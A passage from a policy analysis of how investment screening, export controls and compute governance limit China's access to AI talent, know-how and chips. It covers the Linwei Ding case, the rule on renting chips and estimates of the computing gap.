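| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The last row's figures for 2022 and 2025 come from 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

Since 2022, the share of authors who were educated in China and work there has risen from about 26% to 39%. About half of that gain came from China educating more of the authors, and half from keeping more of those it educated. If the share who stayed had remained at 57%, the overall share would have reached only about 32%. American visa policy may have affected how many stayed, but it has much less influence on how many people China educates.

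The study draws on conference papers, and the leading developers publish less than they used to, so it may miss some of the people who know most about training large models. Peking and Tsinghua universities now employ the most authors in the study, whereas Google did in 2022.

Most Chinese researchers who had settled in the United States stayed there. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, while ten had moved to Chinese ones. In a sample that small, the true share returning to China could be from about 6% to 17%. Even one return can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot in 2023.

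DeepSeek relied less on returnees. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an analysis of the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had been at an American institution at some point, and most of them were now in China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, an earlier study by Johnston and Zegart, found that 63% of the contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

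American hiring or visa rules could have done little to keep know-how from the 145, who could still read American papers and study American models. But foreign experience seems more common among the team's core members. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers, and the 80 with American experience were the most cited group.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

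Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

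While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. When he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme, he cited his experience with Google's internal systems (IANS, *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft*, 2026). MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

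The prospect of investment gave Ding a reason to take the documents, but neither American screening system covered the deal. A Chinese fund was investing in a Chinese company, so no foreigner was buying into an American business and no American was investing abroad.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The judge later sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison. The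 Justice Department is appealing the decision to overturn the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The investment ban came three and a half years after the uploads ended, when much of the information was probably out of date. There is no public evidence that Zhisuan built its supercomputer, which would have required thousands of suitable chips as well as the documents.

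### Trade secrets, contracts and export rules

Trade secret law protects specific methods and documents, but engineers can generally use their skills and experience in a new job. Some employers use contracts to delay such moves. Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some of its British staff to wait up to a year before joining a competitor. If Epoch AI's estimate still holds, a recipe would lose much of its value in that time. But California, where most of the leading American developers are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

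Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"), even if both people are in the United States. A chip design company may therefore need a licence to show its designs to a Chinese engineer. The rule does not apply to American permanent residents, and most training methods are not on the control lists.

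The government could list those methods, but doing so would heavily burden developers. Graduates of Chinese universities made up 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022, according to a study cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Many are now citizens or permanent residents, but a developer would have to get licences for the rest or keep them away from its most important work.

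Deemed export rules also don't restrict who may resign. The Commerce Department went further with semiconductors in 2022, when it began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Some American engineers in China stopped work as a result. A similar rule for model developers could apply to Americans who join them, but it would not bind a Chinese citizen who had left the United States.

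### Visa limits can send talent to China

A 2020 presidential proclamation bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military modernisation. CSET estimated that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. The Trump administration has also proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. The fee would hardly deter a company paying a researcher millions, but a start-up might not be able to afford it.

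Keeping a researcher out of the United States prevents that person from learning at an American developer, but makes them more likely to work for a Chinese one. If the United States had excluded the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, it would have lost the 87 who stayed to stop the ten who left for China. Some of the 87 would presumably have built AI systems in China instead.

In 1950 American officials suspected the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of communist sympathies and took away his security clearance. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme.

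The argument for some limits is that one person can carry a very valuable secret, and the few researchers who return to China may include the most ambitious. But a visa officer cannot know whether a 22-year-old student will found a company like Moonshot. Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, wants the 2020 proclamation repealed because American progress depends heavily on Chinese researchers.

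### China's own limits on travel

China restricts some researchers' travel abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States, and according to other reports, DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The authorities also reportedly kept Manus's founders in the country during the inquiry into Meta's purchase of the company.

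Unlike a review of a share purchase, a travel ban can keep an engineer from taking a job in California. It may also discourage people from coming, since a Chinese researcher in Seattle has less reason to go home if leaving again would require permission. China has struggled to attract foreign scientists despite offering them visas and generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Language and career prospects probably matter more here than travel rules.

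### When screening does reach people

Screening affects researchers most when a foreign company wants to buy their employer. The buyer would get a team that already works together, which is hard to assemble one person at a time. CFIUS can block the purchase, but the buyer can still offer the same people jobs.

A minority investor may be easier to restrain than a buyer whose deal CFIUS has blocked, because the blocked buyer hasn't signed an agreement not to recruit the company's staff. CFIUS could make such an agreement a condition of approving the minority stake. A two-year ban on recruiting would be long enough for most recipes to lose much of their value.

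Investment screening mostly doesn't cover foreign-funded laboratories or university research that a foreign company pays for. Baidu opened an AI laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2014, and Dario Amodei worked there before he co-founded Anthropic. Baidu's researchers later published an early study of how models improve predictably as they grow. Blocking the laboratory might have kept some know-how from Baidu, but American researchers would also have learned less.

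Screening can also cut off the advice that comes with a stake or a board seat. A retired American researcher can still advise a Beijing start-up for a fee, unless the advice includes controlled technology or a former employer's secrets.

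## How does screening compare with export controls and compute governance?

Suppose a Chinese AI developer wants to use 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. It could buy a company that owns them, order them for a data centre in China or rent them from a data centre in Malaysia. Investment screening can stop the purchase of the company. Export controls, which require licences for listed goods, software and technology, can stop the shipment. Compute governance, which governs AI through the chips and data centres it uses, can restrict the rental.

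Export controls have the best evidence of an effect among these tools, because Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones and want more than they can get. It is harder to say how many months the shortage has delayed them.

### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. The first rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip, the H100, but had slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. In October 2023 the department dropped the test for connection speed, so the H800 needed a licence too.

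| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for the fastest AI chips and for advanced chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits to cover the H800 and similar chips |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more tools |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide limits on chip exports and a control on the weights of the largest closed models |
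| April to August 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, then allowed them again |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Opened the way for sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% |
| November 2026 | Restricted the rental of chips to Chinese companies and removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

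The largest loosening was the decision on the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's raw speed. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Actual sales also depend on Beijing, which has tried to do without American chips in order to help its own chipmakers.

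Export controls on chipmaking tools depend on American allies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip features, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. The Netherlands and Japan also restricted some older tools in 2023. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, is still limited to 5–7 nanometre-class manufacturing processes, according to Epoch AI. It plans to get around this limit by stacking circuits vertically, but that method will not reach its AI chips until 2030.

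The control on model weights, which covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, never had much effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule formally deleted the entry from the control list. The government can still restrict particular models, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026.

### The rule on rented chips

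Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. The Commerce Department had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Stanciuc reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) that officials were mapping these rentals in August, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

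The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, or to their foreign subsidiaries. It measures computing power by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The rule sets the limit at a TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts using them for Chinese customers above the limit. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

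A Chinese company can still rent quite a lot of computing power below the limit. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 760 H100s could supply in about five months. The largest models now need much more. A developer could also spread smaller jobs over several unrelated data centres, but would have trouble training one very large model that way because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

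The licence requirement applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it appears not to cover Chinese customers of data centres inside the United States. It also depends on what the exporter knows. A customer can use a Singaporean company to hide its Chinese parent from a chip seller, just as a fund can hide a limited partner from CFIUS.

The same rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Officials considered the risk of diversion from those five countries too high.

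### How much computing does China have?

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. It has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, by Cottier and Bye (2026) for Epoch AI.

They identified the cooling units on satellite images and estimated how much heat these could remove, which indicates how much power the servers can use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. The buildings in operation hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's performance, and all the chips together are equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

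That figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000, so Horinger has between 3% and 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, but none with capacity close to Colossus 2's.

A country could make up for small sites by having many of them, so national totals matter more. The gap in national totals is smaller but still large. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine times. All such figures are uncertain, because nobody publishes a count of smuggled chips and Chinese companies have reasons to hide how many they have.

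Chinese factories are not close to filling the gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory is the main constraint for now. But Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei would have about as much memory as Nvidia, but its chips would do roughly a ninth as much computing per gigabyte.

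Chinese companies would probably own fewer chips than American ones even without export controls, because they have less capital. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* names limited capital as a second constraint on Chinese developers. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

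Still, Chinese developers would clearly buy more AI chips if they could. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. Huawei would have chips to spare if money were the only constraint on Chinese developers, so the supply of chips must also be holding them back.

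### How chips get around the controls

About $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military, according to the commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Assuming each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would be 250,000 chips. If they were all about as fast as an H100, they would have three times the computing power of the Horinger site. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

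Smugglers typically order servers through a company in a country where buyers need no licence or can easily get one, then send them on to China. In March 2026 American prosecutors brought a case over servers made by Super Micro, an American company. A South-East Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion worth, and prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted many of them to China and set out dummy servers for inspectors to count.

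Huawei's AI chips also contained processors that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made in 2023 and 2024 for a Chinese designer, Sophgo. Outside estimates start at about two million processors. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so that would be enough for about a million 910Cs. Huawei had sold about 907,000 by March 2026, so its sales could depend heavily on TSMC's processors and be weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can make. The Commerce Department tightened its rules for foundries in January 2025 and again in November 2026.

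Renting chips remotely may be as important as smuggling them. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities on its Entity List on 23 November. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes reports that officials had stalled the listing for months.

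Rhodium Group estimated that if the government enforced the rules on renting and smuggling and withdrew the licences for the H200, American computing capacity in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese companies could use, instead of six. The American total would hardly change, so without these measures the three routes would supply about half of the computing available to Chinese companies that year.

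### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

Chinese developers can also cope with a chip shortage by using fewer chips or using Chinese ones. DeepSeek used fewer for V3, partly by activating only a small part of the model for each piece of text. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers can copy them and apply them to many more chips. Efficiency therefore helps China produce good models but doesn't necessarily close the gap with the United States.

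Using Chinese chips has been slower. Epoch AI found their software buggy and poorly documented, and expected developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they could get them (*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next main model after R1, and DeepSeek was still answering most users' requests on Western hardware at the time. It has since moved part of that work to Huawei's chips, which handle it more easily than training because a fault interrupts one reply rather than a run on thousands of chips.

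The delivery company Meituan may have got further. It claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this claim is technically plausible. If it is true, Chinese chips can already train large models, and the remaining problem is that there are too few of them.

### Few chips, small gap

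The United States has perhaps seven times as much computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about seven or eight months behind. A large lead in computing power can coexist with a short lead in models for two reasons, although critics of export controls sometimes take the short lead as proof that the controls have failed.

The first is that training one model takes only part of a country's chips. Suppose the United States has 700 units of computing power, China has 100, and a leading model takes 40 to train. A Chinese developer with access to enough of the chips can train that model. After each country trains one, China has 60 units left for experiments and customers, and the United States has 660. The two models might get similar scores, but many more people and companies could use the American one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this distinction,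 predicting that Chinese models would catch up that year while the United States kept its advantage in total computing power. Chinese models did not fully catch up, but the American advantage in chips remains.

The second reason is that AI developers' computing power grows very fast, so even a large shortage amounts to a short lag. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models was growing at least fourfold a year. Better methods also reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Together, these are equivalent to growth of about elevenfold a year. If both countries have the same methods and devote the same share of their chips to their largest models, then:

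Lag in months = 12 × ln(computing ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

If the ratio is seven and growth is elevenfold a year, the lag is just under ten months. This is close to the measured gap, although distillation and published research help Chinese developers and should shorten the real lag.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much delay better enforcement would add. Doubling the ratio from six to 12, as in Rhodium Group's estimate for 2027, would add about three and a half months, or about five months if computing power grew only fivefold a year. A shortage also leaves fewer chips for experiments, which could slow the discovery of better methods and lengthen the delay.

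Recent reports somewhat support the idea that the shortage is having a greater effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and points to both export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell which of the two caused it.

A sevenfold shortage of chips could slow future models more than it slows today's. Parrack argues that as AI systems do more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once.

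Chip controls also do little to stop people outside China from using Chinese models. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the data centres giving the United States its advantage also provide a platform for its competitors. Anyone can run an open-weight model on American chips in Virginia or Frankfurt, so Moonshot does not need its own chips to win those users.

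### Training reports, customer checks and location checks

The November 2026 rule restricts chip rentals through an export licence. Other compute governance proposals would give governments more information about who uses chips and for what.

**Reports of large training runs.** A government can require developers to report when they train a model with more than a set amount of computing. President Biden ordered American developers to do this in 2023 for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act has required such reports since August 2025 for models offered in the EU and trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The reports help a government identify companies whose models a foreign buyer might want. They don't cover models that a Chinese developer trains and uses only in China.

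**Customer checks by cloud providers.** Cloud providers could verify who their customers are, as banks must. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American providers verify foreign customers and report any that trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks, but it had not finalised the rule when Biden left office. The November 2026 rule gives data centres some reason to check customers, since they need to know which large ones have Chinese parent companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a formal system the US government cannot know how China uses American chips, let alone enforce existing rules.

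To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Guangzhou, 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least about 26 milliseconds. A chip just across the border in Malaysia could reply in two or three milliseconds. A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy.

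Dummy servers could not pass this test because they have no key. But a location check would work only against smuggling, not rentals, because it does not show who is using the chip. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for exported AI chips. Nvidia had built an optional version by December 2025 and demonstrated it privately. No public trial has shown how well the checks work against smugglers trying to defeat them.

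CNAS (2025) recommended combining such technical measures with stronger enforcement and help from allies. It also recommended that the United States offer other countries useful AI services, to give them less reason to build their own large data centres.

### The three tools side by side

| | Investment screening | Export controls | Compute governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets covered | Companies, with their staff, patents and factories, and some know-how | Chips, chipmaking tools, listed software and technical information | Computing power, wherever the chips are |
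| What the government can see | A lot about deals that parties file, little about the rest | Licence applications, but little about chips once they are abroad | Very little now; much more with reports and customer checks |
| Speed | Weeks to many months for each deal | A new rule can stop the next shipment, but chips already delivered keep working | A provider can cut off a customer the same day |
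| Reversibility | A forced sale returns shares but not knowledge | Officials can change a rule quickly but cannot recall chips | Access is easy to restore, but the customer keeps any model it has trained |
| Need for allies | Low for American companies, high for similar ones elsewhere | High, especially for Dutch and Japanese tools | High, because many data centres are in other countries |
| Main costs | Less money for start-ups and fewer foreign partners | Lost sales and more demand for Chinese substitutes | Paperwork, lost rentals and less privacy for customers |
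| Evidence of delay | Some in biotechnology, none measured for AI | Strong evidence of a chip shortage; the delay is an inference | Almost none, since the main American rule dates from November 2026 |

Investment screening and export controls impose costs on different companies. A blocked investment hurts a start-up that may have no other backer. When the US government stopped sales of H20 chips to China in 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, but could absorb the loss because it was among the most profitable companies in the world.

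Export controls also require less information about any one company than investment screening does. Officials reviewing a minority stake in an AI developer have to predict what a director might learn and pass on, whereas for a shipment of H100s they mainly have to know how fast the chips are and where they will end up. The chips' final destination has still proved difficult to determine.

### How the tools depend on each other

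Investment screening makes export controls harder to avoid, because CFIUS can block a Chinese company from buying an American company whose chip design it cannot import. Without screening, the buyer would still need a licence to send the design to China, but it could choose the American company's research projects, see its plans and move any work that was not on a control list.

Blocking the sale of Aixtron did not stop Chinese companies from buying its machines, so a government that wants to keep a product from a rival has to control sales of the product as well as ownership of the company that makes it.

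Export control lists also help determine which small foreign stakes CFIUS can review. While the entry for model weights stayed in the regulations without being enforced, lawyers could argue about whether it brought a developer within CFIUS's jurisdiction over such stakes. The November rule settled the question by deleting the entry. Allowing H200 sales did not have the same effect, because the chip still needs a licence.

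Compute rules cover cases that the other tools miss. When a Chinese developer rents 5,000 chips in Malaysia, nobody buys a company and no chip enters China. Before November 2026, the government had no ordinary way to stop this except by blacklisting one of the parties. If the developer bought the Malaysian data centre company, CFIUS could not normally review the purchase, but the new rule could require a licence for using the chips on the buyer's behalf.

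Officials increasingly run these policies together. The Treasury already handles inbound and outbound screening, and it wrote the November rule on rented chips with the National Security Council, according to the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026). This coordination could help officials notice when a company that has failed to buy chips tries to invest in someone who has them. It could also let one trade deal with Beijing loosen several controls at once.

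None of the tools works well unless other countries with chips, data centres or promising companies cooperate. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. A shared supply of computing would give an ally such as Japan something in return for enforcing American rules, which otherwise mostly cost its companies sales.

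### Do the restrictions make China self-sufficient?

Huang and others in the American technology industry argue that tighter controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and that selling to China would keep it dependent on American ones. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions.

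Export controls could plausibly speed up the development of Chinese alternatives. A Chinese developer that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. Once it has no choice, its engineers find the bugs, and Huawei gets a large customer that helps improve the product. Investment screening and compute governance can have the same effect. Chinese buyers whose acquisition is blocked have a reason to fund a domestic competitor, and a ban on renting chips in Malaysia makes a data centre in Inner Mongolia more attractive. Nexperia's Chinese business says it replaced its foreign wafers in less than a year after its Dutch head office cut off supplies.

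But those wafers were for simple chips, and Chinese factories already had the tools to make them. For AI chips, export controls give Chinese companies a reason to develop substitutes while denying them much of the equipment they need. China had also been spending heavily on its chip industry for years before October 2022, and it has held back purchases of American chips even when Washington allowed them. Selling China more chips would probably not persuade Beijing to stop developing its own chips.

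Selling Nvidia chips to China would not take many customers from Huawei in the short run, because Huawei already sells all the AI chips it can make. If Nvidia sold China a million more chips, Chinese developers would most likely use them alongside Huawei's. The argument for selling is stronger over a longer period, because investors will put more money into new Chinese chip factories if they are confident that American competition won't return.

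Rhodium Group's estimates for 2030 make it possible to test how much this matters. They give American computing capacity as a multiple of what Chinese companies can use:

| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser American controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter American controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If Huang is completely right, and tighter controls are the only reason that Chinese production grows quickly, the United States would have five times China's computing power in 2030 under either policy. Tighter controls would still give it a larger lead in the years before, by keeping chips from China that its factories could not yet replace. If Chinese production grows at the same speed whatever Washington does, tighter controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns.

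Tighter export controls could look like the worse choice after 2030. If China had a strong chip industry of its own, it would no longer need American chips, and export controls could do little more to slow it. It could also sell chips and data centres to countries that now depend on American ones. How much this should worry American officials depends on whether a few years' lead around 2027 is worth more than lasting influence later. Anthropic and others expect AI systems to start building their own successors soon, so they think the early lead is worth more. Huang, who expects AI to keep developing at a more ordinary pace, thinks the United States gains more by keeping China as a customer.
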